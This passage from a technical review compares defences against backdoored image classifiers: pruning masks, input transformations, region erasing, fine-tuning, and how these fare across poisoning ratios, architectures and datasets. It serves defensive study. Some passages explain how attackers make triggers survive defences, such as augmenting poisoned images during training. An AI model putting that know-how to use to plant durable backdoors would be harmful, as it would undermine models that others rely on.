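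### Invertible pruning masks

Fine-Pruning and ANP both select neurons to remove. Invertible Masking using Selection (IMS; Dunnett et al., 2025) also checks what the removed neurons do by themselves. It learns a mask that should remove the backdoor and an inverse mask that should remove the clean behaviour and keep the backdoor. If the inverse-masked network still classifies clean images well, the masks have not separated the backdoor from the clean behaviour correctly.

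A network can't function if every neuron belongs to only one side, so IMS lets the two sides share most neurons. Each channel has two learned numbers between 0 and 1. The first, a, sets which side the channel belongs to, and the second, s, sets whether the two sides share it.

mask = σ(k(a − 0.5)) + s · σ(k(0.5 − a))

inverse mask = σ(k(0.5 − a)) + s · σ(k(a − 0.5))

The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and a large k makes it act almost like a switch. For a channel with a = 0.9 and s = 0, the mask is close to 1 and the inverse mask is close to 0, so only the masked network keeps the channel. With a = 0.1 and s = 0, only the inverse-masked network keeps it. With s = 1, both networks keep it whatever the value of a. A penalty on s limits the number of channels that the two networks can't share. Without this penalty, IMS would have to split the network in half.

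The repair then proceeds in three stages:

1. Choose masks so that the masked network agrees with the original on clean images and the inverse-masked network disagrees with it.
2. For each clean image, search for a change that makes the original network switch its answer and makes the inverse-masked network give that same new answer.
3. Adjust the masks until the masked network gives the changed image the label that the original network gave the clean one.

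The inverse-masked network lacks the channels that matter most for clean images, so a change that makes it misclassify an image has to work through shared or backdoor channels. This makes the change a rough substitute for the trigger. Stage 2 searches for a separate change for each image, as SAU does, so IMS doesn't need the trigger to have a fixed pattern.

Dunnett and colleagues checked whether these substitutes were related to the backdoor. In most cases, the network assigned more of the changed images to the attacker's target class than expected by chance. The final ASR was lower where that share was higher. A real defender can't make this check because it requires knowing the target class.

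The table gives medians across the 288 test cases on which they compared IMS with other methods. "Accuracy lost" is the drop in clean accuracy, and "recovery gap" is how far the repaired network falls short of restoring the true labels of triggered images. Lower is better in every column.

| Method | Clean images per class | ASR (%) | Accuracy lost (%) | Recovery gap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | 2 | 29.5 | 3.2 | 66.5 |
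| ANP | 2 | 51.4 | 0.0 | 65.8 |
| IMS | 2 | 5.6 | 17.3 | 38.9 |
| FT-SAM | 2 | 4.6 | 19.0 | 55.3 |
| Fine-Pruning | 100 | 12.4 | 0.4 | 36.7 |
| ANP | 100 | 16.7 | 0.0 | 56.9 |
| IMS | 100 | 4.2 | 6.5 | 21.2 |
| FT-SAM | 100 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 15.5 |

FT-SAM beat IMS on all three measures with 100 images per class, so a defender with plenty of clean data has little reason to prune. Both methods badly damaged the network when given only two images per class, but IMS recovered considerably more true labels.

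ANP looks much weaker here than in the reference setting. It lost no clean accuracy at the median but left an ASR of 16.7% even with 100 images per class, while in the reference setting it lost several points of accuracy and removed nearly all of the backdoor's effect. The wider range of networks and datasets in the new tests may partly explain the difference, but the zero loss also suggests that ANP often deleted too few neurons to affect the backdoor.

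Although it dates from 2018, Fine-Pruning had a lower median ASR than ANP and four other later pruning methods at every amount of clean data. Its median ASR was lower with 10 images per class (6.0%) than with 100 (12.4%), but its recovery gap was larger (56.1% versus 36.7%), so the lower ASR did not mean a better repair. With less data, Fine-Pruning did more damage to the model, which kept more triggered images out of the attacker's class without restoring their correct classification.

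IMS was more consistent across triggers than ANP, but Dunnett and colleagues name Blended and ISSBA, though not WaNet, as attacks against which its effectiveness varied. They also report that IMS does not make networks more robust to reactivation attacks, which try to revive a backdoor after a repair has apparently disabled it.

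## Transforming and augmenting the input

Fine-tuning and pruning change the network. A defender can also change the images, for example by flipping, shrinking or blurring them, in the hope that the trigger stops working.

Developers and defenders can change images at three stages. During the original training, developers usually augment the data with randomly flipped, cropped or rotated copies so that the network learns to ignore such differences. After training, a defender can fine-tune the network on augmented clean images. When the network is in use, a defender can transform every incoming image before the network classifies it.

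Of these methods, only augmented fine-tuning counts as model repair, because it changes a finished model. Transforming the inputs leaves the backdoor in the weights, and the backdoor works again as soon as someone runs the network without the transformation. Researchers still compare input transformation with repair because both aim to lower the attack success rate without losing clean accuracy. Input transformation also requires much less from the defender, who may need neither clean images nor access to the weights. Someone who can only query a model over the internet has few other options.

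### Moving the patch

In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) trained CIFAR-10 networks to respond to a 3-by-3 square in the bottom right corner. Moving the square two or three pixels in the test images cut the ASR from 100% to below 50%. Darkening the square also sharply weakened the attack, but brightening it did not.

A defender who doesn't know where the trigger is can still move it by moving the whole image. Li, Zhai and colleagues tried a left-right flip and a method they call ShrinkPad, which shrinks the image by a few pixels and places it at a random position on a black background of the original size. The table shows the ASR (%) on a VGG-19 network. "Blended" means the same kind of corner square at 20% opacity.

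| Trigger | Unchanged input | Flip | ShrinkPad, 2 pixels | ShrinkPad, 4 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100.0 | 1.1 | 22.7 | 1.6 |
| Blended | 100.0 | 0.9 | 40.8 | 1.8 |
| Label-consistent | 95.6 | 95.7 | 67.1 | 3.7 |
| BadNets, trained with random flips and ShrinkPad | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The ShrinkPad results for BadNets roughly match a simple count of positions. An image shrunk by two pixels fits on the background in 3 × 3 = 9 positions, one of which puts the patch back in its corner. If all positions are equally likely, this happens for 11% of images. The ASR was 22.7% on this network and 14.9% on a ResNet-34. Shrinking by four pixels allows 25 positions, so the patch would return to its corner for 4% of images.

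Flipping reduced clean accuracy by less than one point, and shrinking by four pixels reduced it by between 2.5 and 4.3 points. Flipping had no effect on the label-consistent attack because that attack's trigger is symmetrical.

The last row shows how easily an attacker can respond. Li, Zhai and colleagues applied random flips and ShrinkPad to the poisoned images during training, and the resulting backdoor survived every transformation they tried. (They transformed the clean training images as well, so that the black border could not become a trigger itself.)

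The ordinary patch is also fragile partly because they augmented the images before adding the patch, so the network only ever saw it in one place. Someone training on a poisoned dataset from the internet would normally augment images that already contain the patch. Random flips and crops would then move the patch around, making the backdoor sturdier without any effort by the attacker. This order might also explain why a patch backdoor in BackdoorBench still worked when the patch moved to the other top corner.

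### What each change does to each trigger

**Flipping** moves a patch to the opposite corner. It also mirrors a warp, so pixels the attacker shifted left are now shifted right. WaNet's noise mode trains the network to ignore altered warps, so a mirrored warp should fail unless the training data included flipped images. Hidden noise is mirrored along with the image, and whether it still works also depends on whether the training data included flipped images.

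Shrinking an image replaces neighbouring pixels with weighted averages. If hidden noise adds 6 to one pixel and subtracts 6 from the next, their average contains no noise, but if it adds 6 to both, the average keeps it. Shrinking therefore removes more of the noise when it alternates more finely. A warp shrinks in proportion to the image, so a half-pixel shift in a 32-pixel image becomes a 0.44-pixel shift in a 28-pixel image. The random padding then moves all three triggers, which matters most for a patch whose effect depends on its position.

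**Blurring** can erase a small patch completely. A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. In a 5-by-5 window, a 3-by-3 patch fills at most 9 of the 25 positions, too few to determine the middle value. In a corner of the image, the result depends on how the program fills in the neighbours that fall outside it. Blurring also removes noise that alternates quickly, but it doesn't move edges displaced by a warp back into place.

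**JPEG compression** splits the image into 8-by-8-pixel blocks, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, and rounds each pattern's strength to a multiple of some step. Finer patterns usually get larger steps. With a step of 20, a strength of 7 becomes 0, while a strength of 126 becomes 120. This rounding can erase faint noise, but a high-contrast patch mostly survives, and the larger distortions of a warp should too.

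**Added noise** is a poor defence against a trigger that covers the whole image, because the network can combine weak evidence from many pixels. Suppose a fixed pattern changes each of n pixels by an amount a, and the defender adds independent noise with standard deviation σ. A detector that knows the pattern can then distinguish it from the noise by a factor of about

a√n / σ

With 1,024 pixels and noise three times as strong as the pattern, the factor is 32/3, or nearly 11. ISSBA would do worse because its pattern varies between images. Added noise works against a warp mainly by hiding the small differences between neighbouring pixels that reveal a half-pixel shift. It hardly affects a high-contrast patch.

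These are expectations based on how the triggers work. The WaNet and ISSBA papers do not report ASR under any of the five changes, and Li, Zhai and colleagues did not test either attack.

### DeepSweep: changing the images twice

A trigger can survive input transformation, and fine-tuning may not remove the backdoor from the weights. *DeepSweep* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) combines the two defences. It fine-tunes the network on heavily distorted clean images, then applies milder distortions to every image the network receives.

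To choose the distortions, they tested 71 image functions on three backdoored networks, kept those that left clean accuracy at 70% or more, and ranked them by how much they lowered the ASR. The table shows the six best, each used alone before any fine-tuning. Each cell gives the ASR, then clean accuracy, in percent.

| Image change | Visible corner pattern | Invisible perturbation | Watermark across the image |
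|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0 / 89.5 | 98.5 / 90.0 | 100.0 / 96.0 |
| Random shift, rotation and scaling | 25.0 / 84.0 | 64.5 / 80.5 | 87.0 / 74.0 |
| Median filter on a brightened image | 28.5 / 81.5 | 68.0 / 79.0 | 82.0 / 94.0 |
| Median filter on a shrunken image | 50.5 / 87.0 | 67.0 / 84.5 | 83.9 / 94.5 |
| Shrinking and padding | 62.5 / 87.5 | 65.0 / 84.5 | 94.0 / 95.5 |
| Median filter with raised contrast | 64.5 / 70.5 | 71.5 / 73.5 | 99.0 / 83.5 |
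| Lens-like distortion | 99.0 / 89.0 | 97.0 / 71.5 | 89.0 / 95.5 |

The visible corner pattern was usually the easiest to disable, and the invisible perturbation still worked on about two thirds of images under most changes. Each figure comes from only 200 images, so differences of a few points mean little. The first two columns share a dataset and architecture, but the watermark results come from a different dataset (celebrity faces) and network.

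The library contained both compression and added-noise functions, but none made the top six. The result for noise fits the calculation above. The result for compression suggests that triggers often survive the rounding, or that compression strong enough to remove them reduces accuracy too much.

Applying all six functions to the inputs, without fine-tuning, lowered the attack success rate to a satisfactory level only for the corner pattern. Qiu and colleagues report that the full defence reduced the rate to very low levels for all three triggers, with an acceptable loss of accuracy. The fine-tuning made five passes over 10,000 clean images, four times as many as BackdoorBench gives a defender.

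Augmented images may repair a network better than ordinary ones because they give it more errors to correct. In the table, random shifts and rotations raised the error rate on one CIFAR-10 network from 10% to 19.5%. FT-SAM, which removed ISSBA, has a similar effect but disturbs the weights instead of the images.

The eight attacks in *DeepSweep* include neither ISSBA nor WaNet, so the paper doesn't show whether augmented fine-tuning would remove either backdoor. This gap matters less for WaNet, because plain fine-tuning already removes most or all of that backdoor in the reference setting.

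### Photographs of screens and prints

A camera changes an image in many ways at once, including its sharpness, scale and colour. Nguyen and Tran displayed 50 clean and 50 warped images on a screen and photographed them with a phone. The network classified 98% of the clean photographs correctly and gave the attacker's label to 96% (48 of 50) of the warped ones. With so few images, the attack's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 86% and 99%, but the warp clearly still worked as a trigger after being photographed.

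Two things may have helped. The warp displaces parts of the picture by a fixed fraction of its width, so enlarging the picture on a screen and shrinking it again preserves the distortion. Nguyen and Tran also trained their CIFAR-10 networks with random crops, rotations and flips. If these came after the warping, the network learned to recognise a slightly moved or tilted warp, much as in the sturdier BadNets attack above.

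Li, Zhai and colleagues photographed printed CIFAR-10 images carrying a patch. In all the examples they show, the ordinary BadNets network gave the true label, while the one trained with random transformations gave the attacker's label. We can't conclude from the two teams' experiments that a warp survives cameras better than a patch, because one team photographed a screen and the other photographed paper, and they trained their networks differently. Both results are consistent with training being the deciding factor.

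ISSBA's encoder is based on StegaStamp, a network trained with distortions that imitate printing and photography (Tancik, Mildenhall and Ng, 2019). StegaStamp's decoder could recover 56-bit links from video despite changes in lighting, perspective and distance, and when something covered part of the picture. *Robust Invisible Hyperlinks in Physical Photographs Based on 3D Rendering Attacks* (2019), which presents a rival method, argues that StegaStamp simplifies the camera too much and may fail under varied lighting and shadows.

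ISSBA doesn't necessarily have this robustness. Li and colleagues don't mention any distortions between the encoder and the decoder during training. Without them, the encoder can hide its message in details that a camera or JPEG compression would destroy. StegaStamp's results were also obtained with its own decoder, which includes a component that corrects the image's geometry. In an ISSBA attack, the victim's classifier has to recognise the noise without special training for that task. Li and colleagues report no camera test, so their paper has no figure comparable to WaNet's 96%.

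### Erasing only the suspicious region

Transforming a whole image damages the parts that the network needs. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Beyond Small Patches*, instead try to find the trigger in each image and paint over it. Their method, TRIM, is a black-box defence, meaning that it sees only the network's answers:

1. Divide the image into regions with a general-purpose segmentation model.
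2. Discard the largest regions, which probably show the main object or the background. By default the limit is 25% of the image.
3. Fill in each remaining region with plausible content and ask the network to classify the result.
4. If the answer changes, mark that region as suspicious.
5. Fill in all the suspicious regions of the original image and use the network's new answer.

TRIM also keeps a record of the regions it has examined, so it can skip some of the work on later images. The table shows its results on CIFAR-10 with a 10% poisoning ratio, next to the same paper's results for ShrinkPad. Each cell gives the ASR, then clean accuracy, in percent.

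| Trigger | No defence | ShrinkPad | TRIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 97.2 / 91.3 | 7.4 / 70.4 | 3.3 / 87.2 |
| Blended | 100.0 / 91.0 | 7.1 / 41.7 | 6.1 / 87.9 |
| Simulated physical patch | 100.0 / 93.7 | 10.1 / 86.1 | 4.7 / 84.5 |
| Label-consistent | 99.0 / 92.0 | 9.1 / 85.1 | 1.2 / 82.5 |
| Dynamic | 93.5 / 91.4 | 10.3 / 83.4 | 3.6 / 87.0 |
| Two patches | 91.6 / 89.7 | 38.5 / 71.5 | 3.5 / 84.1 |
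| Distributed | 88.2 / 86.5 | 19.6 / 72.8 | 2.0 / 84.6 |
| Input-aware | 98.1 / 90.6 | 47.3 / 69.9 | 16.3 / 86.0 |

TRIM lowered clean accuracy by 2 to 10 points, more than FT-SAM usually does when clean images are plentiful. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, it reduced the ASR of five triggers from about 90% or more to between 2% and 6%, and lowered accuracy by 1 to 7 points. One of the five uses visible, natural-looking objects that differ from image to image. A sixth, the dynamic attack, had an ASR of only 10.5% without any defence, about the rate expected from guessing among ten classes, so its result after TRIM is little evidence of how well TRIM works against it.

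The ShrinkPad column is somewhat suspect. The networks for BadNets, Blended and the simulated physical patch started with similar clean accuracy, but the same kind of transformation left it at 70%, 42% and 86%, respectively. In Li, Zhai and colleagues' tests, clean accuracy never fell by more than 4.3 points. The low ASR for Blended may only reflect the network's poor accuracy. If it misclassifies 58% of images and spreads its errors evenly over nine classes, about 6.5% of images would land in the attacker's class even if the backdoor no longer worked.

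Input-aware triggers were the hardest for TRIM. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy suggest that patterns which differ between images rarely match anything in the method's memory and are harder to isolate. They did not test WaNet or ISSBA, which would pose a more basic problem because both triggers cover the whole image, leaving no small region to erase. Erasing part of a trigger can sometimes disable it, but processing more of the image reduces clean accuracy, which fell from 78.5% to 38.2% on the ImageNet subset when Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy raised the share of candidate regions that TRIM processes from 0.15 to 0.50.

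The method can also be slow. Filling in one region of a larger image with a diffusion model (a type of image generator) takes almost six seconds, though a simpler technique takes 0.02 seconds.

### Are stealthier triggers more fragile?

In *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write that making a trigger harder to see "often increases fragility to aggressive physical transformation or heavy augmentation". They cite no experiment for this claim, and just before it they mention invisible triggers that withstand routine augmentation.

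The best support comes from STRIP, a detector that the inventors of both WaNet and ISSBA tested. STRIP lays other pictures over a suspicious image and checks whether the network keeps giving the same answer. It measures the variation as entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability that the network gives a class, averaged over all the overlaid copies. H is 0 if the network is certain that every copy is an "airplane", and 3.3 if its answers are spread evenly over ten classes. A trigger that survives the overlays produces a low H, so the defense flags the input.

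Li and colleagues found higher entropy for ISSBA than for BadNets and Blended on both datasets, so the hidden noise stopped working more often than the visible squares did. For WaNet, Nguyen and Tran found entropy in the same range as for a clean network, which they attribute to the overlays breaking the warp. The invisible triggers were more fragile under this kind of change, and that fragility helped them evade the detector.

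Augmentation during the original training gives weaker support for the survey's claim. Gao and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with random crops and flips at a poisoning ratio of 1%. On a ResNet-18, the ASR was 100% for BadNets, 47.9% for WaNet and 0.8% for ISSBA, the order the claim predicts. But they ran no comparison without augmentation, and the fainter triggers might have failed anyway with so few poisoned images. With the same augmentation and ratio, ISSBA reached 87.5% on face photographs with a VGG-16, so crops and flips don't always prevent a network from learning hidden noise.

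Their own trigger, SIBA, is an exception, reaching an ASR of 97.6% under the same crops and flips. It changes at most 100 of a CIFAR-10 image's 1,024 pixels, each by no more than about 3% of the pixel-value range. When 20 people tried to pick the altered image out of five, they succeeded 23% of the time, barely better than chance.

Other results also count against a general rule that invisible triggers are easier to defeat than visible ones. WaNet's warp survived a phone camera. In *DeepSweep*, the invisible perturbation outlasted the visible corner pattern under five of the six changes. In the tests by Li, Zhai and colleagues, flipping the image defeated a plainly visible patch. How far a trigger spreads across the image, and whether the training data included transformed triggers, seem to matter at least as much as visibility.

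Some triggers depend on a transformation. Abbasi and colleagues describe image-scaling attacks, in which the trigger appears only after a program resizes the image. A defence that starts by shrinking its inputs could therefore activate the backdoor.

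## How results change with poisoning ratio, network and dataset

Most of the comparisons so far use the reference setting of one dataset, one network and one poisoning ratio, but attackers can poison fewer images and victims use many kinds of network. Wu and colleagues ran the same attacks and repairs on CIFAR-10 at five ratios and on five convolutional networks. Fine-tuning removes WaNet's warp more easily than ISSBA's noise under all these conditions, at least where both backdoors form, but the patch's survival is much less predictable.

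### Fewer poisoned images

The table shows the ASR on PreAct-ResNet18, in percent. Each cell gives the rate before repair, after fine-tuning and after Fine-Pruning.

| Poisoning ratio | BadNets | ISSBA | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95.0 / 1.5 / 57.1 | 97.9 / 74.8 / 83.5 | 89.7 / 17.1 / 1.1 |
| 5% | 88.7 / 4.5 / 17.5 | 94.9 / 87.5 / 87.1 | 85.5 / 31.3 / 26.1 |
| 1% | 74.7 / 10.4 / 20.2 | 73.4 / 61.3 / 52.8 | 12.6 / 0.7 / 0.9 |
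| 0.5% | 50.1 / 4.9 / 5.0 | 35.7 / 28.0 / 17.0 | 1.1 / 0.8 / 1.1 |
| 0.1% | 1.2 / 1.2 / 0.9 | 1.6 / 1.4 / 1.6 | 0.8 / 0.7 / 1.1 |

At a ratio of 0.1%, which is 50 images, none of the three backdoors forms. WaNet needs the most poisoned data and barely works even at 1%. The low ASRs after repair in these cells are not evidence that the repair worked, because there was nothing to remove. Some triggers need far less data. Fifty images blended with the cartoon cat were enough for an ASR of 56.1%, which fine-tuning only reduced to 52.6%.

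To study why small poisoning ratios fail, Wu and colleagues counted "forgetting events", in which the network classifies a training image correctly after one pass through the data and wrongly after the next. Poisoned images often had more forgetting events than clean ones at ratios of 0.1% and 0.5%, and often had fewer at 5% and 10%. With few poisoned examples, the network apparently keeps losing the link between the trigger and the target class during training.

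How much poisoned data a trigger needs also depends on how the attacker makes the trigger and how the victim trains the model. At the same 1% poisoning ratio, Gao and colleagues found WaNet far stronger than ISSBA, which is the reverse of the result here. However, they used fainter ISSBA noise and trained with random crops and flips, which Wu and colleagues left out.

Poisoning fewer images can make a backdoor harder to remove. Lowering the poisoning ratio from 10% to 5% slightly weakened most of the backdoors before repair, but all eight attacks in the benchmark had a higher ASR after fine-tuning at 5% than at 10%. Among the attacks that change labels, Input-aware had the largest increase, from 1.7% to 89.3%. Wu and colleagues attribute the effect to how closely the network fits clean images, and they found similar trends with other random seeds.

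Two of the eight attacks, the label-consistent attack and SIG, poison only images that already belong to the target class. Here that class is airplanes, and CIFAR-10 has 5,000 of them in its training set, so at a 10% poisoning ratio every airplane carries the trigger. The network is trained on no clean airplanes, and its clean accuracy is about 84.5% instead of more than 93%. Fine-tuning then adds clean airplanes, which forces large changes in the network. After fine-tuning, SIG's attack success rate was 2.4% in this case, compared with 96.4% when half the airplanes were clean.

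ISSBA outlasted the patch under fine-tuning at every poisoning ratio where both backdoors formed. The fairest comparison is at 1%, where they start almost equal, but ISSBA ends at 61.3% and the patch at 10.4%. Under Fine-Pruning, the patch survives better than the warp at 10% but worse at 5%.

Fine-tuning can strengthen a backdoor. At a poisoning ratio of 0.5%, it raised the ASR of Input-aware from 56.1% to 75.6%, and the share of triggered images that got their true label fell from 41.3% to 23.9%. Clean accuracy rose by 2.6 points, so the defender would have thought the network had improved. Fine-tuning also raised the ASR on DenseNet-161 at a ratio of 1%, from 66.4% to 86.1%.

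Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) was much less sensitive to the poisoning ratio for the three main triggers. At every ratio, it left the ASR below 1.2% for BadNets and WaNet and below 2.5% for ISSBA. Against Blended, ANP worked less well as the ratio fell. The ASR after pruning was 2.2% at a ratio of 10%, 12.0% at 5%, 37.0% at 1% and 53.5% at 0.5%. One reason may be that ANP deletes fewer neurons when the backdoor is less pronounced. Against SIG, it deleted 466 neurons at a ratio of 10% and 328 at 5%.

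### Other convolutional networks

This table shows the same three rates at a 10% poisoning ratio on the benchmark's other networks.

| Network | BadNets | ISSBA | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 95.9 / 25.4 / 92.6 | 91.9 / 46.3 / 89.7 | 88.9 / 30.0 / 73.4 |
| DenseNet-161 | 89.7 / 32.7 / 87.5 | 84.1 / 32.8 / 83.8 | 73.8 / 2.3 / 24.6 |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 93.4 / 3.0 / 94.0 | 85.1 / 6.9 / 63.0 | 70.9 / 4.1 / 9.9 |
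| EfficientNet-B3 | 9.5 / 5.1 / 3.9 | 24.4 / 7.1 / 6.1 | 7.9 / 3.6 / 7.4 |

EfficientNet-B3 is of little use for comparing the three backdoors, since none of them formed properly on it. It is also a poor classifier in this benchmark, with 64.7% clean accuracy after ordinary training. Other backdoors did work on it, with Blended reaching 87.8% and SIG 99.7%.

Fine-tuning nearly eliminated BadNets in the reference setting, but it often doesn't on the other networks. After fine-tuning, the BadNets patch still worked on a quarter of images on VGG-19 and a third on DenseNet-161. On DenseNet-161, it survived about as well as ISSBA. On VGG-19 at a 5% poisoning ratio, it survived better than ISSBA (50.6% against 28.2%), although it also started out stronger (94.4% against 81.2%). ISSBA's advantage over the patch, which was 73 points in the reference setting, therefore depends heavily on the network.

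WaNet's ranking against ISSBA is more consistent than its ranking against the patch. Fine-tuning left WaNet lower than ISSBA on all three networks where both backdoors formed, by 16 points on VGG-19, 30 on DenseNet-161 and 3 on MobileNetV3-Large. Compared with the patch, WaNet survived slightly better on VGG-19 but far worse on DenseNet-161.

The BadNets patch does best against Fine-Pruning. In the reference setting, it resisted Fine-Pruning better than WaNet did. This is less likely to be an accident of a single run because, on all three other networks, the patch kept an ASR of at least 87.5% and finished above both invisible triggers. Fine-Pruning hardly altered some of these networks. On VGG-19, for example, it changed the clean accuracy of the BadNets and ISSBA networks by about 0.1 points.

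The 9.9% for WaNet on MobileNetV3-Large is misleading because Fine-Pruning lowered that network's clean accuracy from 78.0% to 24.7%. It did similar damage to the EfficientNet-B3 network attacked with WaNet. The benchmark's pruning step is supposed to stop after a 10% relative loss in accuracy, so either that check or the fine-tuning afterwards seems to have gone wrong.

MobileNetV3-Large was the easiest network to repair by fine-tuning. Even Blended's attack success rate fell from 98.8% to 12.3%, whereas it stayed at 96.1% in the reference setting. Fine-tuning also lowered clean accuracy by between four and five points for BadNets, Blended and ISSBA.

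ANP's success against ISSBA did not extend to MobileNetV3-Large, where it left an ASR of 58.6% and lowered clean accuracy by 5.6 points. It did remove BadNets and WaNet on that network. On DenseNet-161 it removed all three backdoors but lowered clean accuracy by more than seven points for BadNets and ISSBA. Wu and colleagues did not run ANP on VGG-19 because their version lacked batch normalisation (layers that rescale a network's intermediate outputs), and ANP's inventors advise against using it on networks without these layers.

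### Harder datasets

The main ranking from the reference setting also held on Tiny ImageNet in fine-tuning tests by Zhu and colleagues. It is less certain to hold on traffic signs, where FT-SAM removed the warp backdoor but not the patch backdoor in tests by Iwahana and colleagues.

Even before repair, BadNets varied more between datasets than any other attack in the benchmark. At a 5% poisoning ratio, it was weaker on CIFAR-100 and traffic signs than on CIFAR-10, but stronger again on Tiny ImageNet. Wu and colleagues attribute the stronger Tiny ImageNet result to the larger patch they used there. Their CIFAR-10 tests support this explanation, with ASR rising from 64.6% for a single white pixel to 95.0% for a 3-by-3 square and 97.9% for a 5-by-5 square.

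ANP did better on CIFAR-10 than on the other three datasets, including Tiny ImageNet. Part of this gap may be due to the threshold that decides which neurons ANP deletes. Against a BadNets backdoor, a threshold of 0.2 left an ASR of 16.5% on traffic signs and 8.1% on CIFAR-10. A threshold of 0.3 left 0.1% on traffic signs, where clean accuracy fell by 0.9 points, and 2.9% on CIFAR-10, where it fell by 3.9 points. With a well-chosen threshold, ANP would therefore have done no worse on traffic signs than on CIFAR-10. Wu and colleagues did not run the same check on Tiny ImageNet.

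Recovering the true label is harder on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, most triggered images that were no longer assigned to the attacker's class were classified correctly, but on the other two datasets many were assigned to another wrong class. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the number of classes. Accuracy on clean images seems a better explanation, because traffic signs have 43 classes and caused no such problem. A repaired network can hardly do better on triggered images than a clean network does on clean ones, and a clean PreAct-ResNet18 correctly classifies 98.5% of traffic signs, 70.5% of CIFAR-100 images and 57.3% of Tiny ImageNet images.

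The benchmark also includes a small test on full ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and a poisoning ratio of 0.1%. BadNets reached an ASR of 75.9% and Blended 98.6%, whereas the same ratio on CIFAR-10 gave 1.2% and 56.1%. One likely reason is that 0.1% of ImageNet is about 1,300 images, compared with 50 for CIFAR-10. A ratio that has little effect on a small dataset can therefore be enough for a successful attack on a large one. Wu and colleagues did not test ISSBA, WaNet or any repair in this experiment.

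### Vision transformers

Wu and colleagues took a transformer already trained on ImageNet and trained it further on poisoned CIFAR-10 images, enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels. All the backdoors formed easily. The table shows how fine-tuning on clean images affected four of them at a 10% poisoning ratio, with values in percent.

| Trigger | ASR | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
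| BadNets | 94.1 → 8.8 | 94.6 → 42.0 | 38.6 |
| Blended | 99.7 → 7.2 | 96.5 → 41.4 | 36.3 |
| ISSBA | 97.6 → 7.6 | 96.3 → 45.4 | 43.5 |
| Input-aware | 96.3 → 25.1 | 92.1 → 89.6 | 69.9 |

Fine-tuning left the networks unusable, misclassifying more than half of ordinary images, though it finally reduced the ASR of ISSBA and Blended to a low level. With that many errors, about 6% of images would be classified as airplanes even without a backdoor. The ranking of triggers disappears because the repair destroyed most of what the network had learned.

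Wu and colleagues kept the settings they had used for convolutional networks, which may be much too aggressive for a transformer. The transformer backdoored with Input-aware kept nearly all of its accuracy, so fine-tuning does not always ruin a transformer's accuracy. However, it still assigned a quarter of triggered images to the attacker's class. The experiment did not include WaNet.

*PASTA* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) compared a patch with WaNet's warp on a transformer of the same size, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, full ImageNet and a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The patch filled one of the 16-by-16-pixel tiles into which the transformer divides an image. The defences described here only change the input, so they do not test model repair.

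One defence finds the tile the network attends to most and covers it with a black square. This table shows the ASR (%) before and after the defence.

| Dataset | BadNets | WaNet |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ten classes | 99.8 → 11.8 | 92.4 → 78.4 |
| ImageNet, all classes | 99.9 → 3.0 | 96.7 → 88.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.7 → 33.6 | 99.8 → 14.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 97.8 → 1.6 | 99.3 → 1.6 |

The ImageNet results are consistent with the shapes of the triggers, since a black square can cover the whole BadNets patch but only a small part of a WaNet warp. Randomly removing or shuffling tiles on the ten-class subset also weakened the patch trigger more than the warp. Removal left BadNets at 58.2% and WaNet at 92.2%, while shuffling left them at 55.8% and 83.2%. Both defences lowered clean accuracy by more than 17 points.

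The order reversed on CIFAR-10, even though the warp still covered the whole image. The warp may have been fainter there, since Liu and colleagues found that it changed CIFAR-10 images by about a sixth as much as ImageNet images, measured by L2 distance. The black square also did more general damage to the WaNet network on CIFAR-10, cutting its clean accuracy from 98.4% to 78.5%.

Transformers can also respond differently from convolutional networks when a patch moves. In a small convolutional network, a patch worked almost only in the exact position used in training, and its ASR averaged about 10% over all positions. In a transformer trained with a conspicuous patch at the centre of the image, the average was 99.3%. Moving the image to shift the trigger out of position works against a simple patch on convolutional networks, but could therefore fail on a transformer. This doesn't apply to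 every patch, since the BadNets patch that reached 99.9% in its usual place on full ImageNet averaged only 1.2% over all positions.

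## Why some invisible backdoors are easier to remove

Plain fine-tuning usually removes WaNet's backdoor, which is triggered by a warp, but leaves ISSBA's, which is triggered by noise, mostly intact. Both triggers are hard to see and alter pixel values differently in every image. Researchers have suggested several reasons for the difference, but few have tested them by changing the supposed cause and checking whether removal became easier or harder. Most of the evidence is therefore correlations across a handful of attacks.

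### Sharp and flat losses

Fine-tuning moves a network's weights, so a backdoor that tolerates only small moves should disappear sooner. Curvature measures that tolerance. At a minimum of the loss, moving the weights a small distance d in some direction raises the loss by about

½ × curvature × d²

If the curvature is 100, moving by 0.2 raises the loss by 2.0. If the curvature is 5, the same move raises it by only 0.1. If the network was almost certain that a triggered image belonged to the attacker's class, the larger increase cuts its confidence to about 14%, while the smaller one leaves it at about 90%.

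Because curvature differs by direction, Wu and colleagues computed the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes the curvature in every direction, for backdoored networks in the reference setting. They reported its largest eigenvalue, the highest curvature in any direction, and its trace, the sum of the curvatures in all independent directions. They used 1,024 random CIFAR-10 images and measured curvature separately for triggered and clean images.

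On triggered images, the loss was sharp for three sample-specific triggers (ISSBA, WaNet and Input-aware) but flat for two fixed ones, LF and SIG (a pattern of faint stripes). The BadNets patch is also fixed, but its loss was sharp. Wu and colleagues suggest that the patch strongly activates one path through the network.

If sharpness determined which backdoors fine-tuning removes, fine-tuning would remove the sharp ones and leave the flat ones. The table compares this prediction with the benchmark's 2022 results.

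| Trigger | Loss on triggered images | Result of fine-tuning | Matches prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | sharp | removed | yes |
| Input-aware | sharp | removed | yes |
| WaNet | sharp | mostly removed | yes |
| LF | flat | mostly survived | yes |
| ISSBA | sharp | mostly survived | no |
| SIG | flat | removed | no |

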